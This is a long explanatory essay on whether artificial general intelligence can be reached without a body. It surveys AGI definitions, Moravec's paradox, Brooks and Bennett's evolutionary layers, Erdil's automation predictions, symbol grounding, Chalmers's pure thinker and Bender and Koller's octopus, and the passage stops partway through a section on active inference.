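# Can Artificial General Intelligence Be Reached Without a Body? Proposed Shortcuts and How to Judge Them

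## What would count as general intelligence without a body?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, learning, remembering, planning and using language. Human intelligence, the only agreed example at that level, evolved late. Animals sensed, moved and had to stay alive for hundreds of millions of years before any of them spoke, and children still grasp and crawl before they talk. The AI systems that now come closest to general intelligence started with language instead, and most of them have never had a body.

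Researchers in AI, philosophy and psychology have argued for decades over whether general intelligence can be reached without a body. *Embodiment* here means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings, acts on them and receives the consequences. A *shortcut* is a proposed route to general intelligence that omits, replaces or postpones a stage that biological intelligence went through. Starting from text is the largest shortcut anyone has tried.

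These systems are mostly language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers train a language model by giving it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text. They then train it further on images, on examples of good answers, and on tasks it attempts by trial and error, where they strengthen whatever led to success.

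### How definitions of AGI treat physical tasks

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions and concludes that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be required for AGI. On the paper's scale, a "Competent AGI" must be able to learn new tasks and do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks.

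Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of that paper's authors, distinguishes two targets. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole span of human cognition, up to composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories. Legg would test a system on all the typical tasks, then give teams of people full access to it and months to find a weak spot. A physical failure, such as being unable to tie a shoelace, presumably would not count.

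*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored over ten domains worth ten points each. The test omits motor skills and touch so that it measures the mind and not its sensors and actuators. Physical tasks appear only in a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. Some of the test questions are still about bodies. In one picture item, the test-taker must choose the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. In another, they must say whether the refrigerator is to the left or the right of someone facing the kitchen window.

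Their scoring allows for an AGI without a body but requires it to process images and sound. Vision and hearing make up 20 of the 100 points, and working memory for sights and sounds about eight more, so a system confined to text can reach only about 72. GPT-4 scored 27 overall, with no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5 scored 57, including 4 points for vision and 6 for hearing.

Google DeepMind's newer framework is less clear about whether general intelligence requires a body. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. They expect a generally intelligent system to have motor control,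 of either a body or robotic actuators, and list it under "generation" with speech and typing. They do not elaborate on touch and smell because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. Legg and two others co-wrote both this framework and the 2023 paper that made physical tasks optional, so usage of "general intelligence" varies even within one laboratory.

Defining AGI by "cognitive" capabilities leaves it unclear whether controlling a body counts. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, but the brain also controls movement. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that a similar definition from the laboratory's head, Demis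 Hassabis, seems to exclude locomotion. They would drop the term AGI altogether, arguing that evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world and that people feel general only because they cannot see their blind spots. One of the four authors, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, has for years compared AI unfavourably with house cats and with ten-year-olds who can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks.

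The best-known physical test is similar. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, remarked that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned the remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of a householder who has no connection with its makers. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. By the proposal's estimate, a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

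Most of the difficulty comes from the house being unfamiliar. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a wheeled robot named Memo that laboriously completes every step of making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, but adapting to other people's homes remains the hard part. In September 2026, a humanoid robot gathered up bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk in a kitchen it had never seen, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. It brewed nothing, however, and its makers had shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen.

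Passing the coffee test would impress almost anyone, but a failure is harder to interpret because the test combines conversation, search and planning with grip strength. A robot can fail because its fingers overheat or because it lacks intelligence. *Physical AGI* may be a better name for the test's target. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and gains new competence without a redesign for each task. Distinguishing this goal from AGI would at least make clear which one a speaker means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no generally accepted test for AGI, and notes that the executives who announced its arrival that September had not specified a definition.

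### Degrees of embodiment

Systems can have more or less of a body, and a program that only takes in and puts out text is at the bottom of the scale. People read through their eyes, or through their fingertips with braille, but a language model receives text directly as numerical codes. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of perception that humans lack.

Adding images and sound gives the model more information, but the model still receives only what was recorded and can't control where the camera points.

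Tools change that by letting a model act on a computer and receive the consequences. For example, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes a digital agent whose outputs influence its later inputs in this way. The paper reserves embodiment for spatial presence in the physical world, so by its definition the agent has no body.

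A simulated body moves through a virtual space with its own physics, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as a body. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) requires a physical body with sensing and motor control. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) accepts sensorimotor interaction (perception and movement working together) with either a physical or a virtual environment. A practical argument for the broader definition is that skills learned in a virtual environment can transfer to a physical one. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a robot control system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and that the robot then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors new to it.

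A physical robot is at the top, where it matters which part of the system does what. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promotes mainly for operating computers, made the decisions for the humanoid in the unfamiliar kitchen. It chose among five ready-made skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specified what should happen and where. A gaming laptop worked out how the arm should move. The system as a whole had a body, but the language model's role was closer to directing it remotely.

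At the end of 2026, leading language models normally work at the level of tools with feedback. They take in text and images, run programs, operate computers and observe the results. Researchers also give them temporary control of bodies, with uneven results. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot and found that they often failed to understand their environment, although they behaved well when given the same situations as text.

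A system without a body can still learn from more than text. A current model has also learned from photographs and from the results of its own attempts, so an argument that a system trained only on text must miss something may be sound and still not apply to it.

Even text depends on bodies, because people with bodies wrote it. What a model takes from such records is *inherited experience*: knowledge that others gained by acting, passed on to a system that did not act. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of judging from its colour that a banana is safe to eat. Any explanation of that judgement ends with other people who ate bananas of that shade and came to no harm. Tan and Jaiswal conclude that the knowledge is rooted in embodiment. They are right, but it came from other people's bodies, and somebody who has never tasted a banana can still use it. Humans rely on inherited experience too, since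 almost everyone who knows that death cap mushrooms are deadly learned it from others. It is still an open question how much of the original experience survives being written down, and whether words can mean anything to a system that has only the records (the symbol grounding problem).

### Four claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often gets spent on another.

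The most radical view is that a body is part of what intelligence is. In the version stated in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), physical limits, metabolic cost and the coupling of perception to movement are parts of intelligence, not just the circumstances in which it arose. If so, a system without a body lacks part of intelligence, however well it scores on tests. The paper finds converging evidence that human concepts rest on sensorimotor experience, but concludes that ruling out general intelligence in every disembodied system goes beyond the available evidence. That seems right, because the evidence is about how people acquire concepts and leaves open whether they can be acquired another way.

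A separate claim is that intelligence cannot *develop* without a body, even if a finished mind could do without one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. One of its reasons is that the only agreed examples of intelligence have bodies. This is weak evidence, because every agreed example also consists of living cells, and few AI researchers conclude that cells are necessary. Its other reason, the evolutionary continuity between complex animal behaviour and human behaviour, is more persuasive, but it describes the path of only one family of organisms. A stronger case would identify something that agents can learn through a body but not from records. Morris and colleagues allow for this possibility. They exclude physical tasks from their test, but grant that acting in the world may prove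 necessary for gaining the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

A system that passed every cognitive test without ever having had a body should refute the developmental claim. But *NeuroAI and Beyond* also suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be key to the "actual" kind. Anyone who turns to that distinction after seeing the test results has switched from the developmental claim to the claim about what intelligence is.

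An engineer can reject both and still build robots, because a body might be the *easiest route*. Whether it is depends on the time and money required, so the answer can differ between abilities and change from year to year. Physical experience is currently expensive to collect. Sunday Robotics, the maker of Memo, gathers its data by having people do household chores in $400 sensor gloves, and Jacobs reports that one of its founders regrets the lack of a "robotics internet" to match the supply of text. The gloves may be worth using to teach a robot to pour coffee, but they would be a strange place to start for a system meant to prove theorems.

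The remaining claim, which Tan and Jaiswal make alongside the claim that AGI requires embodiment, is that physical skill belongs in the test. Because no accepted test exists, they argue, recognition of AGI will depend on expert consensus, and they expect most experts to withhold agreement until a robot copes with the uncontrolled real world for an extended period. Some might object that navigation and motor control are robotics, not intelligence. They reply that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too, until only abstract planning was left. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks it is obvious which abilities count as cognitive. But a person with both arms in plaster would also fail the coffee test, and nobody would consider them less intelligent for it.

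A system's performance can also convince experts without showing what the system needed in order to learn. A robot might pass the coffee test mostly on inherited experience, and a machine that needed years in a body to learn what it knows might then show all of it through a keyboard.

### Hard requirements and accidents of evolution

The claims about what intelligence is and how it develops both make the body a *hard requirement*, something that any general intelligence must have. The alternative is that the body is an accident, something evolution happened to use. In flight, for example, lift is a hard requirement, because every heavier-than-air machine in level flight must generate an upward force equal to its weight. Flapping is an accident, although a survey of natural flyers would have made it look essential, since birds, bats and insects all flap. A flapping wing both holds the animal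 up and drives it forward, and an aeroplane divides these jobs between a fixed wing and an engine.

Whether general intelligence needs a body depends on which of the body's functions are essential to intelligence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that symbols must be tied to some reality outside themselves, but that the system need not physically occupy that reality. Feedback from one's own actions may also be essential, while muscle seems incidental. A limited energy supply could be either. *What General Intelligence Requires* leaves open whether a system that developed with plentiful computation would lack part of general intelligence or simply have a different kind.

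The comparison with the aeroplane makes the case for bodiless intelligence look slightly stronger than it is, because the aeroplane had theory behind it. George Cayley separated lift from propulsion in 1799, a century before powered flight, and could say what a machine without flapping wings would still have to do. Nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence. Without one, a single working system that lacks some feature is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require it, but any number of failed systems leaves open whether they failed for lack of a body or for some other reason.

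## Does the order in which evolution built minds show what must come first?

There may be no theory of intelligence to consult, but there is a historical record. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and many researchers treat the order in which it worked as a guide to what machines need. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In the line of animals that led to humans, sensing and moving came first, and language and abstract reasoning came last.
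2. Nearly all of the time went into sensing and moving.
3. Whatever took evolution longest is hardest to build, so sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence.
4. Language and reasoning work only with the support of the older abilities.
5. A machine therefore needs the older abilities before it can have general intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that language came late. But how long evolution took to produce an ability is a questionable measure of how hard that ability is to build. Difficulty is an even weaker guide to whether other abilities depend on it, since an ability can be very hard to build without anything else needing it.

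### Moravec, Brooks and Bennett

The best-known version of this argument comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience in staying alive, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that reasoning feels harder than seeing or walking because humans have barely begun to master it, whereas everyone is superb at perception and movement. He added that reasoning works only because this older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

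That addition is hard to reconcile with the observation he started from. If reasoning needs sensorimotor support, a computer without senses should be bad at it, but the computers Moravec described were good at it. He could answer that checkers is a narrow game, and that programmers with eyes and hands had already turned it into rules. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the paradox as evidence about what is hard to build, with little bearing on what reasoning requires.

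In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, who was building mobile robots at MIT, put dates to the same idea. He noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. By these figures, humans have existed for less than 0.1% of the history of life. He concluded that language, problem solving and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". His essay *Intelligence without Representation* makes the same case.

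Brooks concluded from this that engineers should connect a system to the world through sensors and motors instead of typed input and output, and build it from the bottom up. The first layer of his robot Allen kept it from hitting things. The next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places, with obstacle avoidance still running underneath.

By Brooks's own dates, though, more than four-fifths of the time had passed before the first fish appeared. If elapsed time measured difficulty, the hardest part of intelligence would be the living cell, which is implausible. Brooks could reply that single cells also sense and swim, but most of those years still passed before anything resembling eyes or limbs evolved.

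Brooks also considered another interpretation of the same dates. Evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI can start from them. He rejected this because robots run by symbolic reasoning performed worse than robots built his way, but that comparison only tested how well robots get around. Brooks fairly objected to dismissing an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess, and he noted that nobody faults a medical expert system for failing to climb mountains. By the same standard, a symbol system's failure to drive a robot well doesn't prove that it cannot reason.

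*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, grants that researchers may want to study complete agents in real environments, but argues that this does not require robots. It proposes using operating systems and databases as the environments, partly because software experiments take less money, effort and expertise. Today's tool-using language models already work in such environments, which also provide much of what Brooks wanted from the physical world, such as constant correction by something outside the system.

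The most concrete list of layers is the five steps in entrepreneur Max Bennett's 2023 book *A Brief History of Intelligence*. Early worm-like animals could *steer* towards food and away from danger. The first vertebrates added *reinforcing*, or learning by trial and error. Early mammals began *simulating*, or trying out actions in imagination before taking them. Primates added *mentalising*, the ability to model what they and others know and want. Only humans added *speaking*.

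Language models started with Bennett's fifth and last step, and their later training by trial and error resembles his second, reinforcing. The resemblance is loose, because a language model mostly stops learning when training ends, while a fish keeps learning all its life. Researchers disagree about how much simulating and mentalising the models picked up from text. Still, engineers have added something like the second step after the fifth, which suggests that each step does not strictly require the one before it.

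### The argument's current defenders

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, quote Moravec and base a research plan on his explanation. They argue that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations, exist in the circuits that animals use to sense and move. If so, building AI that perceives and moves as well as animals do would be a considerably larger step than going from there to human-level intelligence.

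Zador and colleagues propose an *embodied Turing test* to measure progress. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge converses in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from that of the living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The body can be simulated. Researchers would work up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, checking each artificial animal against recordings of real behaviour. The skills would also get harder, from moving towards food and away from threats to combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a known place, and weighing a reward against a danger. In 2023 Zador and colleagues judged that no system was close to passing.

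The plan's weak point is the assumption that the last step, from animal abilities to language, is small. Beavers, squirrels and octopuses all have the abilities that make up most of intelligence under this plan, and their ancestors had many of them for a very long time, yet only one lineage developed language. Either the last step is larger than it looks, or something other than its difficulty kept the other animals from taking it.

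Zador and colleagues also reject the usual comparison with aeroplanes. They point out that aeronautical engineers never set out to match birds, and that anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study how birds do it. This is good advice for building robots that must move as animals do. It has less force for AGI defined by cognitive tasks, because that definition doesn't require such physical skills.

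Two 2026 papers from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers extend the argument. In the January version of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski writes that language arose only about 100,000 years ago, through minor changes to the primate systems for sensorimotor control and a massive expansion of memory in the cortex. He suggests looking for intelligence in brain systems much older than language. Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language areas, adds evidence from patients and brain imaging that these areas are separate from the systems for knowledge and reasoning.

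The April version of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, with Zador as first author, combines these points to argue that current systems route all their thinking through language, which evolved late, and may therefore have limits that language-based tests will not reveal. Fedorenko's evidence is a reason not to treat fluency as proof of reasoning. But it concerns how human brains separate language from reasoning, and an artificial network need not separate them the same way. The evidence also does not link reasoning to the body, since a reasoning system separate from language could be separate from movement too.

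The April paper also finds that Moravec's pattern still holds "in a new form". The most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, while AI passes medical licensing exams and writes software.

Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a chapter by Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, uses Brooks's elephant to argue against Turing. Turing's 1950 paper suggested asking the machine for a sonnet, which ChatGPT can now write. Tellex and Watkins consider such models very sophisticated "calculators" for words, and they reject the idea that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. According to Brown University, they see robotics as the grand challenge of AI.

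They may well be right that writing sonnets is not enough for intelligence. But a program that writes them without ever having sensed or moved is an awkward case for the view that language can only come after the older abilities. Calling the program a calculator only changes the question from what must come first to what counts as intelligence.

### Why hard to copy does not mean needed first

The order in which abilities evolved cannot by itself show that reasoning depends on sensing and moving, because sensing and moving would have come first even if it did not. Every animal along the way had to find food, avoid being eaten and reproduce. An animal that could prove theorems but not feed itself would have left no descendants. A laboratory supplies its programs with electricity, so it can build their abilities in an order that no animal could have survived.

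Even if Sejnowski is right that language grew out of the machinery for controlling movement, this doesn't show that language must depend on movement, because evolution can only modify what is already there. Two of the three tiny bones in the human middle ear evolved from the jaw joint of reptile-like ancestors, but a microphone doesn't need a jaw. To learn whether reasoning still relies on sensing and moving, we have to study minds that lack some ability to sense or move.

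### Erdil's prediction

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) refines the claim about difficulty. It argues that age cannot be the whole explanation, because basic communication is very old but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Difficulty also depends on how strongly natural selection favoured being better at an ability. Sight and movement are old and were under strong selection, while general reasoning of the human kind is too recent. Communication is old but was under little pressure for most of its history, because an animal gains little by being good at it when its companions are bad at it. That would also help explain why other animals never took the last step to language.

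The genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections, so in Erdil's account evolution designed how the brain learns rather than what it knows. On this view, abilities that were under long and heavy selection run on excellent learning algorithms that engineers have yet to match. Other abilities run on mediocre algorithms, which a computer can beat with more data. Erdil concedes that more time under selection helps only if a better design exists.

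Erdil also proposes a way to tell which abilities have been under selection for a long time: people differ little in them. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks controlling one's muscles is harder than language, and language harder than chess. People see the reverse order because they judge difficulty by how far the best outperform the average. He expects that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI will take over the task. He offers this as one signal among many and admits that it does not always work well.

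In December 2024 he used these ideas to predict what AI would automate earlier:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music, digital art and other art that needs no physical skill
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expected human managers to keep their posts and become more productive.

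The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. He noted that teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but that their jobs require much less visual and manual skill.

Two years later, the broad order has held up as a ranking of what AI can do. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they write working software and publishable prose and produce images and video. AI is further behind in physical work, where a robot that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen is still news. Progress in management is harder to measure, since a manager's higher productivity is difficult to distinguish from a good year for the company. Effects on jobs also have to be judged separately from abilities, because employers can take years to adopt what a system can already do.

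The prediction deserves some credit, but not much. Much of the order was already visible in December 2024, when chatbots wrote fluent prose and useful code and robots struggled with housework. Other explanations fit the same order. Text and code are plentiful, while recordings of robot movements are scarce. A computer can also check a proof or run a program in moments, but finding out whether a pipe still leaks requires physically inspecting it.

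Vision helps to separate these explanations because it is an old ability with plentiful data. Selection on it was intense, but computers became dramatically better at recognizing objects around 2012, when researchers trained neural networks on large collections of photographs using graphics chips. Erdil's account can accommodate this because it includes data as well as evolution. But the age of an ability explains less as data accounts for more of the progress.

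Erdil predicts that machines will be able to do mathematics before they can do plumbing. If he is right, the argument from evolutionary order is weaker, because those machines will evidently not have needed a plumber's manual skills to do mathematics.

### Is there a paradox to explain?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern is real and objects that nobody has ever tested it. A test would plot how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for AI. AI researchers mostly discuss two corners of that plot, tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out those two corners would make almost any set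 of tasks look like a paradox. He thinks the paradox reflects which tasks researchers find interesting and has no predictive value.

This is a serious objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It applies less to Erdil, whose claim is about abilities that natural selection has or has not refined. Predicting share prices can be hard for both people and AI without contradicting him, because selection is not the only thing that makes a task hard. Still, somebody should choose the list of abilities before looking at how machines perform on them. The embodied Turing test could supply half of the list, since its tasks come from records of animal behavior rather than from AI researchers' interests. The other half, recent human skills, would need to come from an equally independent source.

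As for prediction, Erdil did name occupations in advance, and so far the order looks about right. Narayanan can counter with vision, which used to be a standard example of the paradox but stopped being cited once computers improved at it. A defender might say that recognising objects is only part of seeing, and GPT-5's low vision score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues supports that. But if the paradox covers only what machines still do badly, no evidence can count against it.

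Narayanan's remaining objection concerns reasoning, which built on what animal brains had learned over hundreds of millions of years. He suspects that there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. The reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks, but such programs failed in messier settings where people rely on common sense. He uses this argument against forecasts of superhuman reasoning. If he is right, defenders of embodiment would also have the premise they most need, that reasoning depends on the older abilities.

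Those programs ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand, and they lacked common sense. Their failure leaves open where a machine might get it. A language model can draw on inherited experience, and it may absorb much of the foundation along with the reasoning. Narayanan could then be right that foundation and reasoning are inseparable, and a machine could still acquire both without a body of its own.

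## What are the arguments for and against skipping the bodily layers?

People who want to skip the bodily layers (the abilities to regulate a body, perceive and move, which evolution built before language) mostly rely on inherited experience. Their argument has two premises:

1. People with bodies found out how the world works and recorded much of it in text, pictures and video.
2. A system that learns from enough of these records can recover whatever general intelligence needs.

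If both are true, the system doesn't have to live through the experiences itself.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Tan and Jaiswal object that a sentence gives one interpretation of a scene and leaves out most of the scene. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but messiness is a matter of degree and opinion. A more factual description, such as the angle of the corners of a smiling mouth, soon becomes unwieldy and is still incomplete. Even "pork belly can be eaten" is true only if the pork is cooked and the eater has no allergy or religious objection.

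That objection works well against learning from one sentence but is weaker against learning from billions, because the missing conditions turn up elsewhere, in recipes, reports of food poisoning and religious rules. The main gap is knowledge that nobody writes down, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Few people could describe how hard they grip a wet glass, and a video of the hand doesn't show the force. So the premise is more plausible for facts than for skills.

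Another argument for skipping is that a body matters to intelligence only because it does certain jobs, and that other things can do them. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, develops this in detail. They take five published definitions of intelligence and argue that any agent with four properties would satisfy all of them:

- **Motivation** requires ranking some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols.
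- **Prediction** requires neither a body nor grounding (whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about). Language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and seeing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules.
- **Learning from experience** requires a way to value outcomes and a way to get better ones. Programs have managed both in chess and Go.

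None of these requires a physical presence, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They imagine an agent on the internet that must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it could sell, such as fixing code, then compares what each method earns and expands the most profitable one. A human helper transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

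The weakness of this argument is that all four properties come in degrees. A program that learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself has a goal, predicts, discovers what its moves cause and learns from the results, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument shows that an agent can have some of each property without a body, but it leaves open the original question of whether an agent without a body can have enough of each to match a person.

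Ma and Narayanan still expect AI to reach intelligence through embodiment first, because it is so hard to build a digital environment as rich as the physical world. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. These concessions don't undermine their claim about what is possible in principle, but they matter to an engineer deciding what to build.

### Can symbols mean anything to a system without senses?

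Ma and Narayanan take the need for grounding from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who gave the problem its name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad compares a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds another string, looks that up too, and never arrives at anything except more characters. His argument runs:

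1. A program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and the shapes are arbitrary.
2. Defining symbols by other symbols never connects any of them to the world.
3. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, and none for the program itself.

Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. The senses first produce *iconic representations*, analogue copies of what reached the sense organs. The system then reduces these to *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Those features ground a basic set of names, and combinations of names can supply the rest of the language. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

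So Harnad's own solution contains a large shortcut, since a system can learn most words without sensory experience of what they refer to. He only denies that it can learn the basic set of words this way. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, he argued in 2024 that training a language model on images merely replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, because the model encodes the images statistically too.

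The original argument fits older AI better than it fits language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. A language model converts each word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The "shapes" are therefore no longer arbitrary, which undermines the first premise. The second premise still holds, because similarity between words is still a relation between words.

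The philosopher David Chalmers goes after the assumption behind the whole problem, that thinking requires the ability to sense. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form a mental image:

1. A pure thinker that does arithmetic is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
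3. None of the reasons on offer is good enough.
4. So thought does not require senses.

The third premise needs the most defense. Chalmers considers five theories, which tie thought to sensory experience, the surrounding environment, external tools, the body or movement. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. He finds the weak versions much more plausible, but only a strong version would make a pure thinker impossible. For example, having the concept of red may well involve having seen red, but it is much harder to say what someone must have seen, or which muscles they must have moved, to have the concept of two.

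Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp red, pain or walking, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space as mathematics but not as people perceive it. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him.

Language repairs that last defect. A pure thinker that could also receive and produce sentences could think about Obama, because a chain of speakers and writers connects him to the word "Obama" in its input. Most people who think about Obama rely on the same kind of chain. This is probably the best answer to Harnad's second premise, since the people who wrote the dictionary were in touch with the world, and their use of the words helps connect those words to things. But language secures only reference, not full understanding, because a system could refer to red through other people's words and still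 lack the concept that a sighted person has.

One objection is that people can conceive of things that are impossible. Before anyone knew what water was made of, people could conceive of water without hydrogen. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers replies that a system that met every ordinary requirement for thinking but lacked the hidden ingredient would at least be "schminking", which would be on a par with thinking. That reply seems sufficient for AGI, since most definitions of AGI are based on performance, and a system that schminks would meet them.

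However, the argument is little help in working out how to build a thinker. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. He refutes the claim that thought is impossible without senses, but leaves open whether a particular kind of mind could develop without them.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, applies the grounding problem to language models through a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how the second islander will reply to almost anything.

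Then the octopus cuts the cable and takes over the second islander's side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can get by with vague praise. Finally, the first islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

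Bender and Koller use the story to support this argument:

1. A system trained only on the form of language learns which expressions go with which.
2. Meaning is a relation between those expressions and what speakers use them to convey, which usually concerns things outside language.
3. The expressions alone are not enough to recover that relation.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning, and a sufficiently sensitive test will expose it.

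The bear is a poor test of language models, because the octopus has listened to only two people, whereas a language model has read about bears, sticks, rope and weapons in stories, physics textbooks and hunting guides. Someone with a good enough memory could work out from these which sticks would bend, how to bind them and where a bear is vulnerable, without being able to recognise a bear. Chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about bears.

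Bender and Koller could answer that sensible advice is only well-arranged form. That reply protects their claim about meaning, but it means their argument no longer gives a reason to expect that AGI needs a body. If a system can give good advice on any subject without grasping meaning, then failing to grasp meaning no longer predicts failure on cognitive tests. They also restricted the argument to systems trained on form alone, which no longer describes the leading models.

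### Acting and being corrected

The octopus has another handicap besides its lack of eyes, which is that it only listens while it learns. It never tries out a coconut catapult and sees it collapse. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), make this the centre of their case against what they call passive AI:

1. A living thing has to control what happens to it in order to stay alive, so its model of the world must capture the consequences of its actions.
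2. Acting on the world constantly tests that model.
3. This testing is essential to genuine understanding.
4. Generative AI learns its models passively, so it lacks the basis for genuine understanding.

They work within *active inference*, a theory in which organisms act and perceive so as to minimise a quantity called free energy. One common way to write it is:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

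Here *o* is what the organism observes and *s* is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The first term measures how far the organism's belief, q(s), is from the best belief given the evidence. The second measures how surprising the observation is under the organism's model. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can reduce the total by changing their beliefs or by putting on a coat, which changes the observation.

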